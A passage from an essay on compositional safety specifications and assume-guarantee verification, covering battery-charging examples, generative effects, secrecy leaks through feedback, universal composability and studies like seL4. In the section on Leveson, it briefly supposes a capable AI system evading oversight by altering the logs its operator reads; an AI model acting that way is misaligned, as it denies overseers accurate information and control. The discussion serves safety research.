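In other words, it must not matter whether one runs the detailed model and then simplifies, or simplifies first and then runs the simple model. The two models must also agree on what an observer sees, once f has translated it. The rule is then:

if σ translates M into M',
and M' ⊨ (α, γ) with safe states φ,
then M ⊨ (α, γ∘f) with safe states φ∘σ.

Here φ∘σ means "φ holds after translation by σ". The full rule also allows the two machines to take different actions, with a translation between them. Libkind and Myers say that such a theory should cover translations including coarse-grainings and simulations.

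Suppose the battery really consists of two cells, and that one heats up faster than the other:

t₁' = t₁/2 + 6c
t₂' = t₂/2 + 4c

Let σ and f both take the average of the two temperatures. The average of the new temperatures is half the old average plus 5c, which is exactly the simple battery model. So the simple model's certificate carries over to the detailed battery as long as c is at most 4.

However, the certificate now guarantees only that the average temperature is at most 40 degrees. At a steady 4 kW, the hotter cell approaches 48 degrees and the cooler one 32. If a single cell can catch fire at 45 degrees, the proof is correct but bounds the wrong quantity. Anyone auditing the simplified model therefore has to read the translation as carefully as the model and check whether it leaves out anything dangerous.

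The equations must also hold exactly. If one cell lost heat faster than the other, the next average would depend on which cell was hotter, so the current average would no longer be enough to predict it. Many simplified models in engineering are only approximately right, so this form of the rule doesn't apply to them. The Level 4 world models of Dalrymple and colleagues, which come with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law, would need a result of this kind for every simplification.

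### How much work does this save?

Ten parts with 100 states each have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ joint states. A computer checking a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years. The parts have only 1,000 local states in total. Local checks must also cover each part's possible actions, but even with 100 actions per part, that makes only 100,000 state-action pairs.

This growth is the usual motivation for checking systems by parts. Grumberg and Long (1994) call it the state explosion problem, where the number of states generally grows exponentially with the number of parallel processes. Schultz and colleagues likewise write that the complexity of a composite system is generally exponential in the number of subsystems. Still, the ratio of 10²⁰ to 1,000 overstates the benefit of checking by parts. Grumberg and Long mention that checkers can use symbolic representations to handle large sets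 of states at once. A one-line proof can also cover infinitely many states, as in the battery example.

Checking the wiring conditions also takes work. In general, they cover every combination of observations that the parts can produce, which is all 10²⁰ combinations again if each part shows its whole state. In practice, the conditions usually split into smaller ones. If each assumption concerns one input, and one output feeds that input, there is one small implication to check for each wire. A chain of ten parts then needs nine of these checks, plus one at each end.

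Some assumptions can't be split in this way. Suppose ten limiters, each guaranteed to draw at most 4 kW, share a transformer whose assumption is that the total draw is at most 35 kW. No single wire violates that assumption, but the ten guarantees together allow 40 kW. The wiring check finds the problem because it considers all ten guarantees at once. Here the check is a simple sum, but checking a condition that combines many outputs in a complicated way could be as hard as the original problem.

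State counts measure a computer's work, whereas auditors read contracts. Reducing the computer's work usually reduces the auditors' too, since a contract that mentions few variables is quicker both to check and to read. But the rule for combining parts is equally valid for contracts far too long for any person to read.

### What has to be checked again when a part changes?

Suppose a new limiter sets c to min(a, 3). It still guarantees that c is at most 4, so it meets the old contract. Someone has to verify the new limiter, but the battery's proof and the wiring check remain valid. More generally, a replacement is safe if it assumes no more than the old part did and guarantees at least as much.

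The 5 kW limiter breaks the old contract, so the wiring check has to be repeated, and it fails. The engineer could switch to a better-cooled battery, with t' = t/2 + 4c. This battery stays at or below 40 degrees for any c up to 5, so its contract can assume at most 5 kW, and the wiring check passes again. Both parts and one wire have changed, but the station still guarantees at most 40 degrees. If the station is part of a model of a city's grid, and the grid model relies only on this guarantee, nobody has to check the grid model again.

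In the earlier example of 1,000 basic parts and 111 composite parts in three layers, changing a basic part may alter its contract, which may in turn alter the contracts of the three composite parts that contain it. Auditors would then have to revisit these four parts, out of 1,111. They would have to revisit more if a neighbouring part also had to change, as the battery did.

*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) considers a system of two components, M₁ and M₂, in which an assumption A stands in for M₂. A proof that M₁ together with A has the desired property still applies if M₂ is replaced by another component whose behaviours all fall within A. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2019) describes methods for identifying the smallest set of components to verify again after a change, and others for quickly repeating safety checks after a component fails.

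*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies similar ideas to agreements that AI agents carry out. It proposes reusable modules that combine software routines with proofs about them. For example, agreements with different budgets and goals could all use a module that always records a payment instruction before issuing it. But an auditor has to check that the proof's assumptions hold in each new system that uses the module, and combining modules may require further arguments.

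### Chance and stability

ARIA wants bounds on the probability of harm, so a useful framework has to handle chance. In a probabilistic Moore machine, the update gives a probability distribution over next states instead of a single next state. The modeller must decide when a distribution counts as safe. The simplest choice is to require that every possible next state is safe, which leaves the reasoning above almost unchanged.

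A weaker requirement, such as a 99% chance of staying safe at each tick, is harder to work with. It guarantees only about a 37% chance that the part stays safe for 100 ticks. If two independent parts each have a 99% chance of staying safe at a given tick, the chance that both do is only about 98%, so the contract of the whole has to be weaker than the contracts of its parts. Capucci and Myers also treat random parts as independent except for any influence through the wires. If one storm can damage two power lines, the model has to include the storm as a separate part, with a wire to each line.

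Mertens and colleagues show how contracts can contain probabilities directly. In their example, a sender has a collision with probability below 0.1. If the sender meets that bound, a channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8. If the channel meets its bound, a receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7. An assume-guarantee rule then gives the bound of 0.7 for the whole system, and nobody has to construct the joint model.

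Such rules can be extended to systems whose probabilities are uncertain, which is close to ARIA's requirement of safety in every model of a class. But the rules do not carry over directly if the set of possible probabilities has gaps, for instance if a failure rate is either 1% or 10% but nothing in between. They also do not carry over directly to robust models if the unknown probabilities must be fixed from the start and cannot depend on what has happened so far. An auditor could easily overlook these conditions, because they concern the form of the model and not anything visible in the grid or the battery.

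Capucci and Myers also cover systems that change continuously, with Lyapunov functions in place of statements about safe states. A Lyapunov function gives each state a number that is zero at a resting point and positive elsewhere. To certify that the system is stable, one shows that the number falls whenever it is large compared with the input. Take a part whose state x changes at the rate a − x, where a is the input, and use x² as the Lyapunov function. Its rate of change is

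2x(a − x) ≤ a² − x²,

so x² falls whenever x is larger in size than a.

If this part feeds a second one of the same kind, x disturbs the second part. Capucci and Myers track such disturbances with a function they call the slack, and the slacks add up as parts are combined. If the second part receives x/2, the disturbance is at most x²/4, and the decay of x² easily outweighs it. If the second part receives 2x, the disturbance can reach 4x² and the check fails. The chain is still stable, and one can prove it by giving the second part's Lyapunov function a smaller weight, so the failure comes from the chosen certificate, as with the alternating limiter.

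### From algebra to working tools

Capucci and Myers offer an algebra for combining certificates but leave practical implementations to future work. They also plan to develop their treatment of decision processes in which a controller sees only part of the state. Many AI applications would need this treatment.

Capucci and Myers's contracts for Moore machines also cover only statements about safe states. A limiter that always sets c to 0 keeps the battery cool and fulfils its contract, but the car never charges. To rule this out, a contract would have to require that something good eventually happens, and they hope to extend their framework to such properties. Abadi and Lamport's 1994 rule already covers them, so this is a limitation of the new framework, not of assume-guarantee reasoning in general.

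Tools for contracts exist outside category theory. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) observes that the theory of contracts had advanced further than scalable algorithms for using it, and presents a tool that computes operations on contracts efficiently. HAMR goes further towards complete systems, though its documentation calls the verification of system-wide properties a "usable prototype".

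HAMR's worked example shows how much proof the method requires. Seven components generate two numbers between −100 and 100, add 1 to one number and push it back into range if necessary, subtract 1 from the other, and log the result. HAMR generates 111 proof conditions to prove four properties of this small pipeline, and an automatic prover verifies all of them. Thirty-four of the conditions are needed because the two numbers can be processed in either order. Capucci and Myers avoid that problem by having all machines update at the same tick, but real software often runs one component after another.

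People need to read only the contracts and the four properties, not the 111 conditions. The system-wide proof doesn't use the components' code. A separate proof for each component shows that its code fulfils its contract. In the first draft of the example, one condition failed because the engineers had not stated that the number was still in range when it reached the component that adds 1. According to HAMR's documentation, such failures are usually due to the stated property or its supporting statements, and much less often to a component. HAMR's developers also report that AI coding agents can write and verify these specifications with little help. If so, writing contracts may soon take much less work than auditing them.

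### What an auditor gains

For an auditor, the method has four benefits:

- Checks are local. One person can audit the battery and another the limiter, and neither has to understand the other's part.
- Assumptions are explicit. The battery's dependence on a 4 kW limit is written in its contract, where a grid engineer can question it, and not buried in the limiter's code.
- Substitution is safe with respect to the stated guarantees. A manufacturer can supply a different limiter without revealing how it works, as long as it comes with a proof that it fulfils the contract.
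- Re-audits are cheaper. After a change, people need to read only the contracts that changed and the wiring conditions that mention them.

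## When do correct parts fail to explain the whole?

Suppose two of the charging stations stand side by side in a small garage. Each has a certificate that its battery stays at or below 40 degrees if the charging power c is at most 4 kW. But the batteries also warm each other, which nobody put into the model. If n is the temperature of the neighbouring battery, the real rule is

t' = t/2 + 5c + n/10.

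At the old limits, with both batteries at 40 degrees and charging at 4 kW, the next temperature is 20 + 20 + 4 = 44 degrees. This can happen on an ordinary evening. If both batteries start at 20 degrees and charge at a steady 4 kW, they reach 32, 39.2 and 43.5 degrees at the next three ticks, and keep rising towards 50.

Every proof is still correct, but the proofs concern a model without heat exchange, so they don't apply to the garage.

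Engineers can repair the model by adding heat to the interface. Each battery then has two inputs, c and n, and its contract assumes that c is at most 3 and n is at most 40. Its next temperature is at most 20 + 15 + 4 = 39 degrees, so it can again guarantee a temperature of at most 40. Each battery's guarantee satisfies the other's assumption about n, and this feedback loop can be handled by the same induction over time as other feedback loops.

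As with the buckets of water, a system is compositional only with respect to a particular property and interface. The property "no battery exceeds 40 degrees" follows from the contracts if the interface includes power and heat, but not if it includes only power. Someone would know to add heat only after noticing that the batteries warm each other, which nobody could learn from the two original contracts.

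### Generative effects

Adam and Dahleh (2019), in *Generativity and Interactional Effects*, develop a general theory of such surprises. Two systems s and s' combine into a system s ∨ s'. A map φ, which they call a veil, keeps what someone has chosen to observe about a system and hides the rest. The veil has generative effects if, for some s and s',

φ(s ∨ s') ≠ φ(s) ∨ φ(s').

In other words, what one observes about the parts does not explain what one observes about the whole.

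Suppose one network links only points a and b, another links only b and c, and the observer records only whether a network connects a to c. Neither network does, but the two combined do. In a larger example, one network has the one-way links 1→2 and 3→4, and the other has 2→3 and 4→1. Separately, the networks allow a total of four journeys between different points, but together they form a ring that allows all twelve. Adam and Dahleh count contagion and cascading failures in infrastructure as effects of the same kind.

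Generative effects are said to be "not intrinsic to the system", because they depend on the veil. A veil that hides nothing has no generative effects, but an auditor would have to read the entire system. A veil that hides everything has none either, but the auditor would learn nothing about the system.

For veils in between, Adam and Dahleh look for extra information about each part that would restore the link from parts to whole. In the three-point example, it would be enough to also record whether each network connects a to b and whether it connects b to c. They note that in most cases the extra information and the original observations are not enough to reconstruct the full system, so a good interface can be much shorter than a full description. But working out what to add requires knowing the hidden mechanism. *On the Mathematical Structure of Cascade Effects and Emergent Phenomena* (2019)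 traces generative effects to either concealing mechanisms or forgetting characteristics, and the battery contracts are an example of the first.

### Obstructions to compositionality

*Obstructions to Compositionality* (Puca, Hadzihasanovic and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar failure in networks with entry and exit points. For example, two regions, G and H, might share border crossings 1, 2 and 3. A journey starts in G, and the roads within G lead from the start only to crossing 1. Within H, only crossing 3 leads to the destination. Someone who compares these two facts concludes that there is no route.

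However, a driver can reach the destination by leaving G at crossing 1, going through H to crossing 2, returning through G to crossing 3, and continuing through H. Both regional tables are correct, but they leave out journeys that start and end at the border.

If R(G) is the table for G, and a semicolon means "followed by", the relationship is

R(G) ; R(H) ⊆ R(G ; H).

Category theorists call R lax when only this inclusion holds, and strong when the two sides are always equal. The inclusion means that every route found by combining the tables exists, but there may be others. For safety, an auditor usually needs the reverse inclusion, to show that a route is absent, such as one from a secret file to a public network.

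Puca and colleagues define a mathematical object that lists the obstructions to compositionality and ranks them by how fundamental they are. The border example has exactly one obstruction, the missing route, and merging crossings 1 and 3 in G removes it. They acknowledge that these lists add no information to the full mathematical description. The method can therefore organise known failures, but it won't reveal heat that the model leaves out. So far they have applied it only to small examples.

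They also point out that such failures can be desirable. Two entangled quantum particles have a joint state that no pair of separate states can describe, and physicists use entanglement as a resource.

### Secrets that leak through feedback

Computer security has some of the oldest examples of correct parts that form an incorrect whole. In a multilevel system, High users may see secrets and Low users may not. *Multilevel Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes a device that takes two secret bits, H₁ and H₂, and generates a random bit R. It gives R to High users as the output H₃, and gives Low users

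L = H₁ ⊕ H₂ ⊕ R,

where ⊕ adds bits and drops the carry, so 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. Because R is random, L reveals nothing about the secrets, and the device is provably secure in isolation. But suppose someone connects H₃ to H₂, which looks harmless because both are High. Then H₂ = R, the two copies of R cancel, and L = H₁. Low users can now read the secret directly.

McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, raised the problem for a family of security definitions. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, retells McCullough's main counterexample. Two machines pass secret requests to each other in a loop. When a Low user sends a cancel command, a machine with no unanswered request may report "nothing to cancel", though it doesn't have to. A report from one machine doesn't show whether it ever received a request, since it may have answered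 them all. But in the loop, a request that one machine has answered is waiting in the other, so if both machines report "nothing to cancel", a Low user knows that no secret request ever entered.

McLean shows how a malicious program on the High side could use this to send messages. If an idle machine reports "nothing to cancel" half the time, both machines report this together 25% of the time when the program blocks all secret requests, and never when it floods the loop with requests. If each machine answers requests faster than the program can send them, neither leaks anything on its own, so the leak comes entirely from the connection.

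McLean also explains why the usual composition rules don't help with secrecy. We can tell whether a battery exceeds 40 degrees by checking each run of the system separately. Secrecy requires comparing runs, because whatever a Low user sees must also be possible with different secrets. For example, a system that can behave in every possible way is secure because its Low outputs reveal nothing. If we remove every run except those in which the Low output copies the previous High input, the new system reveals every secret, even though each of its runs was also a run of the secure system. Abadi and Lamport's rule and Capucci and Myers's safe-state contracts cover only properties that can be checked one run at a time.

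Composition is easier without feedback. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference, a standard secrecy property, survives composition as long as there is no feedback. They also gave a method for preserving it when there is feedback. McLean found that several secrecy properties survive when one system feeds another, but that fewer survive in general when the second system also feeds the first. Unfortunately, as *Multilevel Security* observes, feedback is everywhere in real life.

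One response is to require a stronger property of each part. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, proposed "restrictiveness", which a composite system has whenever all its parts have it. McLean recommends a simpler property, separability, under which any permitted Low behaviour can occur together with any permitted High behaviour. Separability is also preserved when parts are connected in a feedback loop. But it rules out systems in which Low users affect what High users see, including one that delivers ordinary mail to people with a security clearance.

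### Security in every environment

Cryptographers had a similar problem because their early security definitions considered only a single run of a protocol. Canetti (2001) notes in *Universally Composable Security* that some natural protocols satisfy such a definition but become insecure when just two copies run at once. For example, a commitment is the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. It may hide a bid perfectly, yet a rival may be able to turn it into a commitment to a slightly higher bid without learning either number. This doesn't matter when there is only one commitment, but it makes the scheme unsuitable for sealed-bid auctions.

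One could describe each troublesome environment in the definition of security itself. According to Canetti, this leads to definitions of "ever-growing complexity" that still cover only the environments someone thought of. Canetti's solution, universal composability, has three ingredients:

- An ideal process F, in which a trusted party does the job. For an auction, this party would collect the bids in private and announce the winner.
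- An attacker, who may control some participants and parts of the network.
- An environment E, an arbitrary program that stands for everything else. It chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and can exchange information with the attacker at any time.

A protocol π is secure if for every attacker A on π there is an attacker S on F such that no environment can tell, with more than a negligible probability, whether it is dealing with π and A or with F and S. In symbols, for every A there is an S such that for every E,

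E(π, A) ≈ E(F, S).

An attacker could therefore do anything to the ideal process that an attacker can do to the real protocol. Canetti proves that protocols with this property remain secure as parts of larger protocols, whatever else is running at the same time. Hedges' open games similarly describe a player's behaviour in every possible environment.

Some tasks can't meet this standard. Broadbent and Karvonen (2022), in *Categorical composable cryptography*, use string diagrams, a categorical notation of boxes and wires, to derive limits on what two or three parties can achieve. Without some trusted set-up, the parties can't achieve composable commitments or composable broadcasting. The guarantee also covers only the channels in the model. If a chip's power consumption reveals its secret key, the proof doesn't cover that leak, which is the same limitation that the proofs about the garage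 have.

### Explanations that agree locally but not globally

One can divide a system's behaviour into regions, instead of dividing the system into parts, and explain each region separately. Interpretability researchers often do this when they explain what a neural network does on one kind of data. Wang (2026), in *Separation and Gluing of Explanations on Sites of Dynamical Systems*, proves that such explanations may agree wherever they overlap and still not combine into an explanation of the whole system.

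Wang's counterexample has four states and two inputs:

| State | On input a | On input b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | outputs 0, stays in 0 | outputs 0, goes to 2 |
| 1 | outputs 1, stays in 1 | outputs 1, stays in 1 |
| 2 | outputs 1, goes to 1 | outputs 1, goes to 1 |
| 3 | outputs 1, stays in 3 | outputs 1, goes to 2 |

An explanation here is a simpler machine that ignores the difference between a and b. One explanation covers states 0, 1 and 2: the output is always 0 starting from state 0, and always 1 starting from state 1 or 2. A second explanation covers states 1, 2 and 3, and its output is always 1. The two agree on the shared states, 1 and 2, but no single explanation agrees with both. On input b, states 0 and 3 both lead to state 2, where the machine would have to continue with 0 to match the first explanation and with 1 to match the second.

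The counterexample depends on a lenient standard for local explanations. A machine that goes from state 0 to state 2 outputs 1 next, so the explanation that state 0 always gives 0 is wrong after a single b. Wang allows this explanation because the definition uses separate translations for the state before a step and the state after it. If each state had only one translation, no explanation of states 0, 1 and 2 could ignore the difference between a and b, and an auditor would discover the problem without looking at state 3. So the example mainly counts against explanations that people check only one step at a time.

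For explanations without memory, Wang gives an exact condition for when they do combine. Suppose we explain a car's braking force by its distance from a pedestrian. All the camera images that show the same distance form a set called a fibre. If every image comes from either bright day or deep night, each fibre has two separate pieces. The car may then brake gently at 10 metres by day and hard at 10 metres by night, so day and night each have a correct explanation in terms of distance, but no single one covers both. If the images also include every shade of dusk at every distance, the fibres are connected. Explanations that together cover the whole range and agree where they overlap must then give the same force for the same distance, so they combine into one.

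Wang calls a fibre robustly disconnected if it splits into separate pieces and so do the fibres of all nearby values. Local explanations always combine if and only if no fibre is robustly disconnected. The theorem assumes continuous maps, a closed and bounded range of inputs, and outputs that vary over a connected range. Wang has no such result for explanations with memory, which most machines would need.

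Approximate explanations can also fail to combine even when every pair of them can be combined. Suppose three regions require outputs at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2. The midpoint between any two corners is within 1 of both, but every point is at least about 1.155 from one of the three corners. With a tolerance of 1.1, every pair of regions therefore has a joint explanation, but the three together have none. Wang shows that if outputs consist of d numbers, it is enough to check groups of d + 1 regions. This takes far fewer checks than testing groups of every size, but still many, since 1,000 regions form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

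Wang's main results use ordinary topology and geometry. Wang says the categorical framework supplied the questions but not the proof techniques. This is weaker support for category theory than davidad and Lynch's claim that nothing else has a chance.

### What categorical cyberneticists say

Researchers in categorical cybernetics take these failures seriously. *How Naïve Dynamic Programming can Fail* mentions a workshop that Capucci and Hedges organised on non-compositionality in complex systems. In a 2024 post for the CyberCat Institute, Hedges describes a machine-learning case where composition seems to work until the system learns too much at once.

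Suppose that rain affects the level of a river, and the river affects the reading on a gauge. Let φ give the probability of each river level for a given amount of rain, and ψ the probability of each reading for a given river level. Somebody who sees only the reading wants to infer the rain, starting from beliefs π about how much rain is likely. If inv(φ, π) is the backward inference from river to rain, the chain rule for the two stages is

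inv(φ;ψ, π) = inv(ψ, π;φ) ; inv(φ, π).

We infer the river level from the reading, and then the rain from the river level. We can compute these steps separately if the inference about the river starts from π;φ, which is what the beliefs about rain imply for the river. The interface must therefore include those beliefs.

In what Hedges calls passive inference, φ and ψ are fixed and the system learns only the backward steps. It reaches the right answer if it learns to infer the river level first and then the rain. In active inference, the system also learns φ and ψ, so its beliefs about the river keep changing while it learns to infer from them. Hedges and a collaborator, Toby Smithe, think, but have not proved, that such a system can fail to reach true beliefs even if its environment never changes.

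Hedges calls emergence the opposite of compositionality and hopes that emergent learning might be responsible for intelligence and creativity. If so, the most capable learning systems might be the hardest to explain part by part. That would not refute the case for compositional specifications, because auditors don't have to read an AI system's internals. But it would be a problem for world models that include people or AI systems that learn from one another.

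Jade Master (2024) considers a machine whose state other machines can change. Master calls a set of starting states "locally safe in a global context" if no chain of influences starting from any of them, including chains that pass through other machines, can take the machine outside its safe states. A pump might never leave its safe states on its own, for example, but its normal operation might open a valve elsewhere that floods it. Checking the combined machine directly may take too long, so Master proposes calculating which states can lead to which along each connection, then following every path of connections that returns to the machine.

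Master calls the proof that the method works "half-completed". It also has two limits that matter for the garage. If the connections form a loop, there are infinitely many paths to follow, so someone still has to find a shortcut. Each influence in Master's model also depends on the state of one machine at a time, but a battery's next temperature depends on both batteries at once.

### Is safety a property of the whole system?

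Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety is a property of whole systems. On this view, nobody can establish that a battery is safe by examining it alone, because accidents can come from interactions between parts that all work as intended. The garage would be an example. Leveson also considers the managers and regulators whose job is to keep the machinery within safe limits. They can do this only if they get accurate information, understand it and have the power to act.

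A defender of compositional specifications can accept most of this. A system-level specification can state that no battery in the garage exceeds 40 degrees, just as the specification of a self-driving car can rule out collisions without defining a pedestrian. The composition rule requires a separate check of the wiring, so it doesn't assume that safe parts form a safe whole. Richer interfaces can include heat and some of the people. For example, a specification might treat a regulator as a part that receives incident reports within a day and can order a shutdown.

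I think this reply refutes the claim that compositional methods cannot express system-level safety, but it doesn't solve Leveson's practical problem of finding all the influences that matter. For example, the regulator's willingness to use its legal powers is much harder to write down than the powers themselves. A capable AI system makes the problem harder because it may be able to influence the people and programs that oversee it, for example by altering the logs that its operator reads. Each such influence requires another wire in the diagram. A typed interface only stops engineers from drawing a wrong connection in the model, so the AI system could still create one in the world.

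### What does a richer interface cost the reader?

In the garage, the repair requires one extra input per battery and reduces charging power by a quarter. It becomes more restrictive as the number of neighbours grows. If four neighbours each warm a battery as much as one did before, the 40-degree contract works only if c is at most 0.8 kW. With five, it allows no charging.

There is also more to read when parts affect one another. If 20 batteries all warm one another, their contracts contain 380 assumptions about neighbours. Engineers could shorten the contracts by treating the air in the room as another part. Each battery would then depend on the air temperature, and the air temperature would depend on the 20 batteries, making 40 connections in total. But this works only if a single temperature describes the air well enough, which it won't if hot air collects in a corner.

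The table in the border example also grows when we make it compositional. Suppose region G has one starting point and 100 crossings. The original table has 100 entries, one for each crossing that might be reachable from the start. To make routes compositional, the table has to cover journeys between any two of the 101 points, which takes up to 10,100 entries. That number doesn't depend on how many roads lie inside the region. A large region therefore still has a short interface if it has only three crossings, but there is hardly a useful summary of even a small region with thousands of them.

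Under universal composability, someone who audits an auction system needs to read only the ideal process, which may take a few lines. The definition that makes those lines meaningful is much harder to read, and the 2018 version of Canetti's paper is about a hundred pages long. Farshim, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *UC, Categorically*, restate the framework in category theory for systems with a fixed number of parties and sessions, and verify their version of the composition theorem with a short sequence of string diagrams. By requiring the output type of each step to match the input type of the next, they also found and corrected minor oversights in the standard formulation, which cryptographers had used for years. Canetti had already addressed some of these in a recent tutorial. An auditor who reads only the few lines about the auction therefore depends on specialists to get the underlying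 definition right.

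## What has happened when people tried to divide real systems?

The charging station divides neatly because it is an invented example with one wire between its two parts. Real systems may not, and researchers have been testing this since the 1990s. Most of their evidence is about checking done by computers, but it is also relevant to human audits, because computers and auditors both need short, accurate assumptions about each part to check a system part by part.

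### Every way to cut a system in two

For years, few people could test assume-guarantee reasoning on many systems, because somebody had to write the assumptions by hand. Automatic methods changed this in the early 2000s. Suppose we want to show that two parts, M₁ and M₂, together have a property P. A learning algorithm proposes an assumption A, a machine that stands in for M₂, and a checker answers two questions:

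- Does M₁ have the property P as long as its surroundings behave as A allows?
- Does M₂ always behave as A allows?

If both answers are yes, the whole system has the property. If either is no, the checker returns a run that shows why. Either that run reveals a real error, or the algorithm uses it to propose a better A.

Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, used tools of this kind to compare division with monolithic verification, which checks the whole system at once. For a set of systems and properties, they tried every way of sorting a system's parts into two groups. A system with n parts has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 such divisions, which is 511 for ten parts and more than half a million for twenty. They also kept adding copies of the repeated tasks in each system to see how the divisions performed at larger sizes. They ran the experiment with two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA.

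Division rarely helped. It could verify a property on a larger system than monolithic verification could in only a few cases, and then the system was just a few steps larger. An earlier version of the study, from 2006, had the same result. According to its abstract, in *Publications of George Avrunin*, the result "raises doubts about the usefulness of assume-guarantee reasoning".

A likely reason is that the assumption can be almost as complicated as the part it replaces. If M₁ and M₂ have 1,000 states each, together they have up to a million. Replacing one of them with a five-state assumption reduces that to at most 5,000. But if the smallest adequate assumption has 900 states, there are still up to 900,000 combinations to check, and the checker has to find the assumption first.

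Cobleigh and colleagues tried every two-way division, so a poor choice among them can't explain the result. But a system that divides badly into two parts may divide well into five. Engineers can also design a system to divide well, whereas this study took its systems as they were. The result gives auditors reason to be cautious about what division can achieve, but it isn't evidence against the necessity claim, which could be true even if many systems divide badly.

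### Better divisions

Nam and Alur had more success, also in 2006, with a program that chooses the division automatically. It groups a system's variables into clusters of similar size with few dependencies between them. This sometimes cut the time or memory needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

The tool in *Recomposition* (Dardik, Porter and Kang, 2024) splits a system into many components, rather than just two, and then regroups them into a problem that is easier to check. It finished 29 benchmarks, while a checker that takes the whole system at once finished 24. But each was faster on 14 benchmarks, and they tied on five. In one benchmark, a protocol that databases use to agree on whether to commit a transaction, regrouping reduced the number of states from about ten million to fewer than 200,000 but only roughly halved the running time.

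Useful divisions exist, but someone has to find them. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) used assume-guarantee reasoning on large verification problems and found that it offered no instant solution. Success depended critically on constructing suitable "abstraction modules", simplified stand-ins for the parts. Someone has to do this work before an auditor can benefit from a well-divided specification.

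A division that suits a computer may also be hard for people to read. Conboy, Avrunin and Clarke (2013) used models of a clinical process and a medical device to derive what the device must do for the process to be safe. This is the same task as finding an assumption about one part of a system. When the process and the device behaved in complex ways, the derived requirements were often complex and hard to understand. The researchers then divided each requirement further to make it easier to read.

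There is some evidence in the other direction. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that finds a separate statement about safe states for each component, like the statements φ in the contracts for the charging station. In two case studies, a computer found these local statements more efficiently than one statement about the whole system. The researchers also found that the local statements gave insights into the system that the global statement did not, but this was their own judgement of their own examples, not a test with independent readers.

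### Parts that nobody can specify

All these methods require a description of each part's behaviour. A neural network that recognises pedestrians usually lacks one. As Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath point out, developers typically train such networks on labelled data, without formal requirements.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that the network may not need its own specification. They would specify the end-to-end behaviour of the whole system, or at least of a subsystem that can be specified precisely. Their example, like the later one from Dalrymple and colleagues, is a self-driving car that must keep its distance from every object. Seshia and colleagues still want a specification of the network's interface for testing, but they think a computer could infer an adequate, though inexact, one from examples of behaviour.

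The composition rule for contracts can handle a part without a specification if we give that part a contract that guarantees nothing. In the charging station, the limiter's contract assumes nothing about the requested power, so a neural network could make the requests instead of a driver. The battery would stay at or below 40 degrees whatever the network did. For some applications, ARIA has in mind a more elaborate version with a main controller, a monitor that watches it, and a backup controller. The certificate covers the behaviour of all three together.

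This works only if the other parts can keep the system safe on their own. A car can't avoid pedestrians without some information about where they are. For such cases, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead separates the controller and the vehicle's physical dynamics, which standard tools can analyse, from the camera and the neural network. A computer then works out what the first side needs from the second, and this assumption replaces the missing specification.

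For example, suppose a plane taxis along a centre line and is safe within 2 metres of it. At each tick, a correct reading from the network moves the plane one metre closer to the line, or keeps it on the line if it is already there, and a wrong reading moves it one metre further away. If the plane starts on the line, three wrong readings in a row put it 3 metres off. So does the sequence wrong, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, which gives distances of 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3 metres. The weakest assumption that keeps the plane safe is that, in any stretch of readings, the wrong ones outnumber the right ones by at most two.

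An auditor can understand that sentence without knowing how the network processes images, but someone still has to check whether the network satisfies it. If each reading independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that three given readings in a row were all wrong would be one in a million. In fog, however, after one wrong reading the next is more likely to be wrong too, so the real risk could be much higher. A monitor on the plane would need information besides the readings themselves to detect which are wrong.

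Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, look for failures instead of proofs. One tool analyses the vehicle, another analyses the neural network, and together they look for situations in which a network error makes the whole system fail. The researchers tried this on a model of an automatic emergency braking system. The division is useful because many network errors don't make the system fail, and the search can concentrate on those that do. For example, if the network misses a distant obstacle, the car may still have time to brake after the next image.

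These proposals count against one version of the necessity claim, that auditors need a readable specification of every part. A system can have a short specification even when one of its parts has none. But each method still separates the network from everything else and relies on an explicit connection between the two, which is also evidence that composition helps.

The world model remains the hardest thing to write. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list all the variables that matter in rush-hour traffic. They also warn that if a model allows for everything the surroundings might do, a verifier is likely to report so many false problems that its results become useless. This is a problem for Dalrymple and colleagues' suggestion to describe people only by the range of things they might do. A pedestrian might always step into the road, so a car that is safe in every permitted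 case may hardly be able to move. To exclude such cases, the modeller needs narrower assumptions, and those need auditing. Seshia and colleagues propose assumptions that the car can check while it drives and explain to its human operator, if it has one. They accept that these assumptions may have to be stronger than necessary, in which case the car would sometimes stop when it could safely have continued.

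### A kernel and a helicopter

The best-known success in dividing a system is seL4, from computer security. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and which can communicate. *seL4: Formal verification of an OS kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a proof that the kernel's code meets its specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, for a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. The work took roughly 20 person-years, including time spent developing reusable methods and tools. If effort grew only in proportion to length, a system of ten million lines would take about 23,000 person-years.

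The kernel itself did not divide well. After the team added interrupts and new ways of managing memory, verifying the kernel again took one and a half to two person-years, about a third of the effort they had already spent. The new features required new statements about safe states, and the team had to show that all of the kernel's code, including code that had not changed, kept them true. Even the most abstract version of the specification took about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the C code.

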